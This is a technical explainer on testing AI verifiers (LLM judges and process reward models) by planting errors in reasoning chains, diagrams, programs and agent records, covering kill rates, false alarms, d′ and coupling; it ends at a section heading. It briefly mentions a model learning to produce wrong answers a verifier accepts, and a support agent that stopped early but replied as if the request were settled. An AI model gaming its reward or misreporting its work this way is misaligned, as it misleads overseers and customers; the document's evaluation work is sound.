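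Another method compares the wording of the passage a verifier quotes with that of the faulty passage. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, made 713 faulty versions of research papers, each with one planted error, and asked five models to quote the passages with the most serious mistakes. Their program counts how many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the quoted passage into the faulty one. If the two are more than 50% similar on this measure, the program counts the error as caught. The team also asked a language model whether the passages matched, and accepted a match from either method.

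They checked these methods against human judgement on 190 replies from a pilot. Word comparison found 79% of the true catches, and 69% of the matches it reported were correct. The language model did worse on both counts, at 62% and 63%. Accepting a match from either method found 90% of the catches, with 68% of matches correct. On 253 replies from the main study, the combined method found 62 of 63 catches and reported 6 false ones. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out 32 replies on which the human annotators disagreed, since those were probably the hardest to match.

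Both methods check only whether the model quoted the right passage. A model that quotes it but explains the error incorrectly still gets credit, so the result measures how well the model locates errors.

A language model can also judge whether the explanation is right, though its verdict depends heavily on its instructions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, counts a planted error as caught only if the review identifies that specific error and the judging model quotes a passage from the review that matches the altered text. The judging model must also justify its decision, which makes the decision easier for a person to audit.

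*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used three models from different companies to match reviews with 357 errors planted in 30 papers. The three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. In about a third of cases, mostly because the panel's verdict was uncertain, one of the models rechecked the decision using the full paper. These rechecks reversed only 2.7% of all decisions. The method is therefore consistent, but all three models could wrongly count the same vague complaint as a match. The human check of the matching covered only one paper, so it provides little evidence of accuracy.

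The remaining common method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and measures how close their directions are, with 1 meaning the same direction. Xi and colleagues decided against this method because a paper often makes a similar point in several places, so a model could quote the wrong passage and still score a match. The method suits short descriptions of a fault better, and Delcourt and colleagues used it for those.

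### Eleven edits to class diagrams

Delcourt and colleagues started from 50 class diagrams, each paired with a written description of the software system it represents. Experts had curated 45 of these pairs, and the team made five simpler ones. They defined 11 operators and applied each once to every diagram where it could work, which gave 547 mutants. Five operators edited the diagram by rule, and the other six used a language model to invent the new element. Each operator also produced a short description of the defect, such as "the class Library is missing".

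The six judges were three models (Gemma 4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex), each with a brief prompt and a more detailed one. Each judge listed the problems it saw in every mutant. If d is the description of the planted defect, c₁ to c_n are the judge's complaints and E turns a text into its embedding, the mutant counts as killed when

**the largest of cos(E(d), E(c₁)), …, cos(E(d), E(c_n)) is at least 0.55**

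The team chose the 0.55 threshold using 209 hand-labelled replies from GPT-5-mini. At that threshold, 86% of the matches were real catches, and the method found 95% of the real catches. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the team apparently used the same replies to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy. Complaints in the other two models' replies may also be worded differently.

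The overall kill rate was 82.4%. If the matching was as accurate overall as it was on the 209 replies, the true rate would be closer to 75% (0.824 × 0.86 / 0.95). The rate varied widely by operator.

| Edit | Kill rate |
|---|---|
| Remove an attribute (a property of a class) | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible class that the description doesn't justify | 76.5% |
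| Add a plausible attribute that the description doesn't justify | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a class that belongs to the implementation | 86.6% |
| Add an attribute that belongs to the implementation | 92.6% |
| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

The three deletions have the lowest rates, as omissions often do in other tests. The 11 rates average just under 81%, or 77% without the two easiest edits. The reported total is slightly higher than the 11-rate average. The two figures should be closer, since the operators produced almost equal numbers of mutants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

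These kill rates had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of each judge's criticisms that human annotators found valid, and the two measures ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of judges in the same order. With only six judges, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, and two unrelated rankings would agree on 11 or more pairs about one time in seven. The human labels are also uncertain, since annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the criticisms and another annotator had to settle the rest.

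The kill rate and the human check agreed on the main practical choices. Both favoured the detailed prompt, which raised the kill rate from 77.7% to 87.0% and the share of valid criticisms from 26.9% to 48.6%. Both also ranked GPT-5.3-codex first and Gemma 4 last when the two prompts were combined. A closer match would be surprising, because the kill rate depends on missed defects and the human check on unfounded criticisms.

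The 82.4% and the 0.55 threshold come from diagrams, so they should not be carried over to reasoning chains. The procedure can be. Each operator outputs a description of its error, a program matches complaints to these descriptions, a person checks a sample of the matches, and the results are reported by operator. Matching will probably be harder for reasoning. Most complaints about a missing class will include its name, but a reasoning error can be described in many ways. For the pen mutant, "the shop cannot sell more pens than it received" is a good catch, though it shares few words with the description "step 2 adds the faulty pens instead of removing them". The incorrect complaint "step 2 removes the faulty pens instead of adding them" shares nearly all of the description's words.

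### Why long lists of complaints score well

Delcourt and colleagues counted the planted error as caught if at least one complaint matched it, and did not penalize the other complaints. Suppose that a complaint about something else has a 5% chance of matching the planted error by accident. If these accidental matches are independent, a judge that makes two such complaints has about a 10% chance of a false catch, and one that makes ten has about a 40% chance. A long list also gives the judge more chances to include the planted error, even if it is poor at telling which of its complaints matter.

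Xi and colleagues let each model list up to ten passages, ranked by seriousness. GPT-5's first choice contained the planted error in 9.0% of cases. Counting its first three choices raised the rate to 19.2%, and counting all its choices raised it to 39.1%. The number of choices counted also changed how the models ranked. Grok 4 had a higher rate than DeepSeek Reasoner on first choices (8.8% to 5.9%), the same rate on the first three (16.3%), and a lower rate on all choices (23.4% to 35.2%). DeepSeek typically listed nine passages, and Grok four or five.

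The extra catches may well be real, and someone willing to read nine complaints might prefer DeepSeek. But that reader also has to deal with the complaints that aren't about the planted error, so a kill rate based on free-text complaints should come with the average number of complaints per list.

A tester can estimate how often matches are accidental by running the verifier on the base chain and comparing the errors it reports with the description of the planted error. The base chain doesn't contain that error, so any match must be false. If 10% of base chains produce a match, the kill rate on the mutants probably includes a fair number of accidental matches too.

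### When the verifier gives a score

A PRM makes no complaint to match, but the tester can compare its scores before and after the edit. If the planted error is in step k, the score drop is

**drop = score of step k in the base chain − score of step k in the mutant**

One rule counts a catch when the score drops by at least some minimum from the base chain to the mutant. Another uses only the mutant's score and counts a catch when it is below a fixed threshold. This table uses invented scores for step 2 of the pen chain.

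| | Base chain | Mutant | Drop | Drop of at least 0.30? | Mutant below 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM A | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.35 | Caught | Missed |
| PRM B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | Missed | Caught |

PRM A's score clearly drops at the error, but a system that accepts every step scoring above 0.50 would still accept it. With PRM B, the system would reject the error, but PRM B gives the correct step only 0.56, so the system might reject many correct steps too. The threshold rule is the better test if the PRM will be used with that threshold. In best-of-N selection, only the order of the scores matters, so PRM A's larger drop is more useful, at least if its scores for other chains are equally steady.

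Many systems combine the step scores into one score for the chain, and the method they use affects the size of the drop. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of the base chain 0.98, 0.95 and 0.96, and those of the mutant 0.98, 0.30 and 0.85. The chain's score falls by 0.65 if it is the lowest step score, but by only 0.11 if it is the last step's score. Using the lowest score can also hide a drop. If step 1 had scored 0.25 in both chains, the chain's score would have stayed at 0.25 despite the large fall in step 2.

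### How two PRMs respond to edits

PRMProbe, the method in *Reward Under Attack* (2025), makes eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions and records how PRM scores change. The main finding was that rewording hardly changes scores, but many corrupted chains also keep unchanged or high scores. A successor with the same main title, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), gives figures for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. GPT-4o made the edits, a model checked them, and the researchers inspected every pair whose score changed by more than 0.5.

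The table shows the average change in the chain's score, with the standard deviation in brackets. A negative number is a fall.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
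| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Add an invented assumption to the chain | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The first four edits leave the meaning alone and barely change either PRM's scores, so a large drop after a planted error is unlikely to be a response to new wording. These results can also help set the minimum drop. If the score changes after rephrasing are roughly bell-shaped, only about 5% of rephrased chains would have their scores fall by more than 0.06 with Qwen or 0.10 with Skywork. A larger drop after a planted error is therefore probably due to the error.

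Of the other four edits, only the invented assumption puts an error in the chain itself. The other three change or remove the question and leave the chain unchanged. They are a useful test of whether the PRM compares the solution with the problem, but removing the question doesn't make a correct calculation wrong.

Qwen's average change of −0.78 for the invented assumption combines many scores that fell by the full 1.0 with many others that hardly moved. If every score had either fallen by 1.0 or not moved at all, this average would mean that Qwen caught about 78% of the errors and missed about 22%. The real distribution isn't quite that simple, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report the share of chains that fell below a threshold, so an exact kill rate isn't available.

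The comparison that makes Skywork's fall of 0.15 look much worse isn't fair, because Tiwari and colleagues score the two models differently. They use the lowest step score for Qwen, which they describe as trained to find the first error, and the last step's score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In their published example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step. If the later steps never use the assumption, the answer stays right and Skywork's score should stay high. Depending on the problem, the assumption might not be an error.

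Some of the paper's descriptions don't match its table. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen largely fails to. In the table, Skywork's average fall is 0.20 and Qwen's is 0.32. They also write in a figure caption that Qwen misses invented assumptions, but its average fall for them is 0.78. They suggest that PRMs may mainly detect fluent writing, but this is hard to reconcile with Qwen's large falls for changed numbers and invented assumptions, since those edits leave the chain about as fluent as before.

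## Separating detection from readiness to object

A verifier that flags every chain has a kill rate of 100%, but its verdicts are useless. A verifier that passes every chain is just as useless, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge which passes every response reports an accuracy of 100%, however many responses are wrong. Most verifiers fall between these extremes, and their kill rates alone don't show how much comes from detecting errors and how much from a general readiness to object.

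### Two rates and their difference

To tell these apart, the tester also runs the verifier on the base chains. Let H be the kill rate and F the false-alarm rate, here the share of base chains that the verifier flags. Paired discrimination is the difference:

**paired discrimination = H − F**

A verifier that flags 60% of all chains at random has H = F = 60%, so it scores 0. A perfect verifier scores 100 percentage points.

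Suppose a tester has 100 pairs, each made up of a mutant and its base chain. The verifier flags both chains in 20 pairs, only the mutant in 60, only the base chain in 5 and neither in 15. H is 80%, F is 25% and the difference is 55 points. The 20 pairs in which it flagged both chains cancel out, because it gave the same verdict with and without the planted error. This can be a little harsh, since the verifier may have objected to some oddity in step 1 of both chains and also noticed the planted error in step 5. The tester can check this if the verifier's replies name the steps it objected to.

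Statisticians call this quantity, H − F, Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain why it matters when a verifier's verdicts serve as the reward in training. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, correct answers earn 1 − F on average and wrong answers earn 1 − H. The difference is H − F, so a verifier with an index of 0 rewards correct and wrong answers equally on average. This assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. In practice, a model may learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is much more harmful than random mistakes at the same rate.

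### Sensitivity and threshold

H − F still depends partly on how readily the verifier objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to remove that influence. It treats the verifier as if it formed a single number for each chain, the amount of evidence that something is wrong, and objected whenever that number passed a threshold. The numbers for correct chains follow a bell curve, and those for mutants follow a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas for d′ and for the threshold, c:

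**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. When c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the two curves, and a negative c means the verifier objects more readily.

The three invented verifiers below are equally good at telling faulty chains from correct ones and differ only in their thresholds.

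| Verifier | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 50% | 2% | 48 points | 2 | +1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 2 | 0 |
| Ready to object | 98% | 50% | 48 points | 2 | −1 |

If a system will use the verdicts unchanged, H − F is the more relevant summary, because nobody will correct a badly placed threshold. If the developer can move the threshold, for instance by choosing a new cut-off for a PRM's scores, d′ better indicates what the verifier could achieve. Unlike H − F, though, d′ relies on the assumptions about the two curves.

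### Three judges on 450 chains

Mittal and Arike measured both rates in *C2-Faith*. They used 450 solutions of 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from what came before. The model might flip a comparison, swap two quantities, add an assumption or misapply a rule.

In the first test, three models from 2025 received the steps up to and including the rewritten one and judged whether it followed from the earlier steps. They then judged the original step in the same way. The last three columns of this table can be calculated from the first two.

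| Judge | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points | 2.15 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points | 2.15 | −0.54 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points | 2.66 | −0.07 |

DeepSeek has the highest kill rate, but it also flags nearly three in ten correct steps. It comes last on H − F and ties with GPT-4.1 on d′. o4-mini comes first on both.

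H − F and d′ give different comparisons of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek because the two models have different thresholds for objecting. GPT-4.1's threshold is close to neutral, where H − F is highest for a given sensitivity. DeepSeek objects much more readily, which lowers its H − F but not its d′. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, raising DeepSeek's threshold to match GPT-4.1's would make its H and F almost identical to GPT-4.1's.

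The 6-point gap between them on H − F could also be due to chance. With 450 chains, treating the samples as independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 6.5 points. o4-mini's 10-point lead over GPT-4.1 is well outside its margin of error of about 6 points.

The tie on d′ depends on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small language models, using the probability each gave to its own answers to factual questions. It failed for all three. The narrower curve was between about 0.5 and 0.85 times as wide as the other in most conditions. When the widths differ, a tester can use another measure, where s is the width of the curve for correct chains divided by the width of the curve for mutants:

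**d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s × z(H) − z(F))**

With s = 0.6, GPT-4.1 would score 2.15 and DeepSeek 1.83. If the curve for correct chains were wider by the same ratio instead, DeepSeek would lead 2.35 to 2.02. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one pair of rates, which isn't enough to estimate s. The tester would need verdicts at several thresholds, which are easy to get from a PRM's scores and harder to get from a judge. Cacioli's models were judging their own answers, so there is no particular reason to use a value of s from that study.

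The false-alarm rates themselves are open to two doubts. First, Mittal and Arike describe the judges' input as the steps without the problem. The judges were prompted to approve a step only if the context contained everything needed to derive it. Some "false alarms" may therefore be cases where a judge followed the instructions and rejected a correct step that took a number from the problem. Second, a language model had rewritten every faulty step but none of the correct ones. H − F could include some reaction to the rewriting, which the test can't measure because it has no correct rewritten steps.

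### Whole chains and missing steps

In the second test, the judges read a whole chain and named the first step that didn't follow, or said that there was none.

| Judge | Flagged the mutant | Flagged the base chain | H − F | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 points | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 points | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 points | 68.0% |

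The kill rates are about as high as before, but paired discrimination is much lower. A whole chain gives the judge more correct steps to object to, so its false-alarm rate will usually be higher per chain than per step. If GPT-4.1 had checked 13 steps separately, each with an 11.4% chance of a false alarm, it would have flagged about 79% of the correct chains, but it actually flagged 54.9%. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 99%, about twice the real figure. A tester can't work out one rate from the other, and should measure whichever one matches how the verifier will be used.

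False alarms probably also explain some of the localisation errors. When judges flagged a mutant, the step they named was on average 0.4 to 1.2 steps before the planted error. Judges were prompted to name the *first* bad step, so a judge that wrongly objects to step 4 will not name the planted error in step 7.

In the third test, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle part of each chain. For a chain of 13 steps, the lowest level removes one step and the highest removes six. The judges rated how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. GPT-4.1 also produced reference ratings, using the original chain and the list of deleted steps.

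| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges rated incomplete chains too highly by this standard. Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, more than half of each judge's ratings were 3 or 4, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are present. The judges also ranked the chains poorly. At the highest level of deletion, the rank correlation between their ratings and the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek. At the lowest level, DeepSeek's correlation was about zero.

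The size of the overrating is uncertain because GPT-4.1, not a person, produced the reference ratings. A model given a list of deleted steps may lower a chain's rating for each one, even those a reader could easily supply. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, but there is no sign that it gained much from this, since o4-mini came closer to the reference on average. The judges' own average ratings are firmer evidence, and they fell by only 0.6 to 0.9 points on a 4-point scale between the lightest and heaviest deletions. The paper gives no ratings for intact chains, which would have been the equivalent of a false-alarm rate.

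### A threshold that moves

A verifier's readiness to object can change even when the work it reviews stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, such as the budget. The customer review that revealed the problem was always shown. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked its work.

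Long, confident accounts led the reviewers to raise more false alarms, but not to miss more errors. The reviewers caught about 99% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most detailed ones, while false alarms rose from 39% to 60% overall and from 58% to 96% for one model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In this version of the test, the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. Adding the names reduced false alarms sharply, but they still rose with the length of the account in three of the five models.

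The data can't show whether sensitivity stayed the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the threshold moved, because d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and never fell much, but d′ depends on the size of the experiment when H is 100%. In that case z(H) is infinite, so the researchers applied a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of judgements. With 285 judgements and no misses, H becomes 285.5/286, or 99.8%, and d′ is about 2.7. With ten times as many judgements and still no misses, d′ would have been about 3.3. H − F fell from about 60 points to 40.

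A tester who uses d′ should therefore plant some errors hard enough for the verifier to miss. It also helps to keep the amount of explanation the same in mutants and base chains, since adding a reassuring sentence could raise the flag rate even without an error.

### The support desk

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* shows the benefit of pairing, using a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A correct agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the exact amount or passes the case to a person, and replies. The software will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so an agent can break the procedure and still reach the right result. A program plants a fault by changing one action in a correct run and replaying the rest, so the simulation produces the later entries in the record.

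There are six types of fault, with 50 examples of each. Four of the types leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. The table compares two judges that use the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first receives only the request and the reply, and judges whether the reply is a good resolution. The second receives the whole record and checks each step. The paired figures are in percentage points.

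| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: H | Reply-only judge: paired | Step judge: H | Step judge: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
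| Stops early | Yes | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |

The reply-only judge could not have detected the wrong refunds, despite its 76% kill rate, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty record as for the clean one. It also flagged 10 of 17 clean replies about refunds with a restocking fee, the only cases in which this type of fault occurs. The other kill rates in the first four rows have the same explanation.

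When Mohammadi reran this judge two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its kill rates on the four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times. Someone comparing only kill rates would have reported that the judge had become much worse at detecting errors, when it had no ability to detect them in either run.

Subtracting an overall false-alarm rate does not fully correct for this. Across all six types, the reply-only judge flagged 61.3% of the faulty records and 33.0% of the clean ones, a difference of 28.3 points. When Mohammadi compared faulty records with the clean records they came from, the difference was only 16.3 points. The paired figure covers only the 251 faults whose clean record was in the test, which may explain a little of the gap. Most of it is probably because more of the faults were in refund cases, which this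 judge flags more often even when nothing is wrong. *C2-Faith* avoids this problem by making exactly one mutant from each chain.

Pairing also shows the weakness of the 8-billion-parameter judge that flagged all 100 clean records. Its paired discrimination was −1.2 points, but its F1 looked respectable at 0.85. Three-quarters of the 400 test records were faulty, so flagging every record would have given an F1 of 0.86.

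### Whether the fault reaches the verifier

Software testers similarly distinguish weak from strong mutation, a distinction Mohammadi traces to a 1982 paper by William Howden. In strong mutation, the usual kind, a test kills a mutant only if the wrong internal state carries through to the output. In weak mutation, the tester checks the program's state just after the altered statement and counts any difference as a kill.

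In a reasoning chain, the steps correspond to the internal state and the final answer to the output. Suppose step 2 of the pen chain reads "96 + 15 = 81" and the answer is still 162 dollars. A verifier can catch this error only if it reads the steps, because the problem and the answer are unchanged.

For each mutant, the tester should therefore check whether the verifier receives exactly the same text as it would for the base chain. A program can do this. The texts may be identical by design, as with the reply-only judge, or by accident, for example if the software cuts off long inputs before the faulty step. If the kill rate is meant to measure how well the verifier detects errors in the text it receives, it should exclude these mutants. They are still worth running, because the paired difference on them should be zero, and any large departure from zero means that the verifier's verdicts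 vary from run to run.

A verifier may miss a fault in the material it receives because of its instructions. Mohammadi tested this by giving the 14-billion-parameter model the full record but asking only whether the reply was satisfactory. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the model's paired discrimination fell from 100 points to 69. It still flagged every refund with a missing check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order twice.

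Both judges could see the invented promises, but both did badly on them. Each promise was one of four fixed sentences that the program added to the reply. The step judge caught the voucher offer all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. With so few sentences, its 18% kill rate mostly reflects how often the voucher came up.

### Edits that should change nothing

Unedited base chains can't show whether a verifier is reacting to signs of editing, so testers can also make harmless edits, like the rewording of the pen chain.

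Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, did this with programs from a programming contest. From 134 accepted programs, they made 348 faulty ones, each with one of four faults: a number type too small for large values, a boundary off by one, a loop that stops one round early, or a plus changed to a minus. They also made 207 harmless edits, either adding a comment or changing `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two do the same thing.

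Four judges estimated the probability that the contest would accept each program. Amin and colleagues counted a reaction when a judge's estimate was more than 0.05 below its estimate for the original. They used only originals to which the judge had given at least 0.5. The last column shows how accurately each judge ranked 517 real submissions, measured as the probability that it scored an accepted program higher than a rejected one (guessing would give 0.5).

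| Judge | Reacted to a fault | Reacted to a harmless edit | Difference | Accuracy on real submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) | 67 points | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 61 points | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) | 48 points | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) | 68 points | 0.70 |

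DeepSeek reacted to more than one in seven of the edits that changed nothing, while Claude hardly ever did. Claude therefore matched GPT-5.2 on the difference between the reaction rates for real faults and for these edits, despite a lower rate on real faults. Yet DeepSeek was clearly the best at ranking real submissions and Claude scored lowest, so a judge that is good at one task can be mediocre at the other.

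Some of the reactions to harmless edits may not have been caused by the edits. The real submissions included 17 pairs of identical programs, and the judges sometimes gave the two copies different estimates. The originals were also selected for scoring at least 0.5, and a program that did so partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time, even if unedited. Both effects also apply to the faulty programs, so subtracting the harmless-edit rate should remove most of them. This is another advantage of using harmlessly edited programs, rather than unedited ones, as the control.

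The selection also leaves out ordinary false alarms. GPT-5.2 scored 75 of the 134 accepted programs below 0.5, and its row of the table excludes them. Its difference of 67 points therefore describes only how it responds to edits in programs it had scored at 0.5 or higher. It would reject more than half of the good programs if used to accept or reject them at that threshold. Hu and colleagues excluded errors already in the base record, which may have made Mistral Large look better in much the same way.

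A test can also consist entirely of harmless edits. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined four programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. Xin rewrote the reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection is then certainly a false alarm, so no person has to label anything. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

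The four programs accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Xin scored each program only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. The two lowest come from two settings of the same software library, and most of the errors in those settings involved spaces and punctuation. These errors are easy to fix, but a tester who used only neatly formatted answers would have missed them.

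The program that accepted 87.3% never rejected a correct answer. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. If a tester counts a crash as a rejection, a program that crashes often will seem to catch many errors and raise many false alarms, so it is clearer to report crashes separately.

Xin also planted errors by changing whole-number answers by one. Three of the programs rejected all of these. The fourth rejected every one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, because it treats numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal. Its overall kill rate was 84%, but that figure depends only on the share of large numbers in the test.

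### When errors are rare

Most error-injection tests contain about as many faulty chains as correct ones, or more. In ordinary use, errors may be much rarer, and even a modest false-alarm rate can then produce more false flags than true ones. If p is the share of chains that contain an error, the share of flags that are right is

**precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)**

In the first *C2-Faith* test, where half the steps were faulty, about 90% of the steps o4-mini flagged were actually faulty. If only 5% of steps were faulty and o4-mini still flagged the same shares of faulty and sound steps, that figure would fall to 32%. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for DeepSeek.

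Mohammadi makes the same calculation for the support desk. With faults in 5% of records, only 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be right. The step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean records, so its estimated precision is 100%. But with so few records, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, which would lower its precision to 55%. To show that at least 90% of its flags would be right, a tester would need to establish a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%, which would take roughly 740 clean records with no false alarms. Clean chains are usually easier to collect than mutants, so a test should rarely have too few of them.

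The formula also assumes that the verifier does as well on the errors it will meet in use as on planted ones. Mohammadi made a small check of this by letting the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 refund requests itself. Fixed rules and a check of the final result found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped early. The step judge, rerun on the newer software, flagged 6 of these 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program planted. It also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. In all 4, the agent had repeated an action, which may be a real fault that the rules don't cover.

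The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, a difference of about 46 percentage points. The difference for the step judge was 38 points, though it had done better than the reply-only judge on the planted faults. With only 13 faulty runs, this reversal could easily be chance, and the same model was both the agent and the judge. But in all 7 of the faulty runs that the step judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent the customer a reply that read as if the matter were settled. The planted early stops always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request.

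## Whether seeded errors stand in for the errors models make

Mohammadi's step judge did worse on the agent's own early stops than on planted ones. People usually measure a kill rate to learn how well the verifier will do on natural errors like these. Planted errors might stand in for natural ones in three senses.

The strongest claim is equal difficulty, meaning that a verifier that catches 80% of planted errors will also catch about 80% of natural ones. A more modest claim is equal ranking, meaning that the verifier that scores better on planted errors also scores better on natural ones, even if both verifiers do worse on natural errors. An individual planted error is coupled to a natural one if every verifier that catches the planted error also catches the natural one.

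Seeded errors are good enough for choosing between two verifiers if they rank the verifiers in the same order as real errors would. Estimating how many bad chains will get through requires seeded errors that are as hard to catch as real ones. Studying the mutants a verifier missed in order to fix its weaknesses relies on coupling, which means that a verifier that catches the seeded errors will tend to catch real ones too.

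### The same dispute in software

Software testers have argued for at least twenty years about whether seeded faults can stand in for real ones. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) concluded that mutants, which are faults generated by rule, were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real faults from five Java programs with about 230,000 mutants, using test suites written by developers and suites generated by software. They controlled for code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, because a suite that runs more of the program has more chances to detect any kind of fault. They still found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting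 real faults. This supports the view that mutants and real faults rank test suites the same way, but it doesn't show that they are equally hard to detect.

Suite size could also produce such a correlation. A suite of 500 tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more real faults than a suite of 50, even if its individual tests are no better. In 2018, researchers who held size fixed found only weak correlations. Suites with high mutation scores still caught more real faults than random suites of the same size, so mutants were a useful guide to improving a suite, even though the score was a poor predictor of which faults it would catch.

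A verifier's readiness to object can have the same effect as suite size. Among verifiers that are equally bad at telling right from wrong, those that object more often can have higher kill rates on both seeded errors and models' own errors. A comparison of kill rates therefore needs to allow for false alarms before it can support the claim that the two kinds of error rank verifiers the same way.

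Coupling is easier to study in software because a tester can see exactly which tests fail. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang and colleagues compare the set of tests that fail on a mutant, T_m, with the set that fail on the real bug, T_b:

**overlap = (number of tests in both sets) / √(size of T_m × size of T_b)**

If four tests fail on the mutant and only one test, from those four, fails on the real bug, the other three miss the bug and the overlap is 1/√(4 × 1), or 0.5.

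The team improved the overlap by showing a language model a similar real bug before asking it for a mutant. In one case, the real bug mixed up rows and columns, and the model made the same mistake in the new program. Across 1,991 real Java bugs, the average overlap was 38%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that also used language models. For 93% of the bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also detected the mutants, compared with 58% for the earlier method. Coupling evidently depends heavily on how the tester makes the mutants, and even at 38% overlap, many tests catch one fault and miss the other.

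### Real bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

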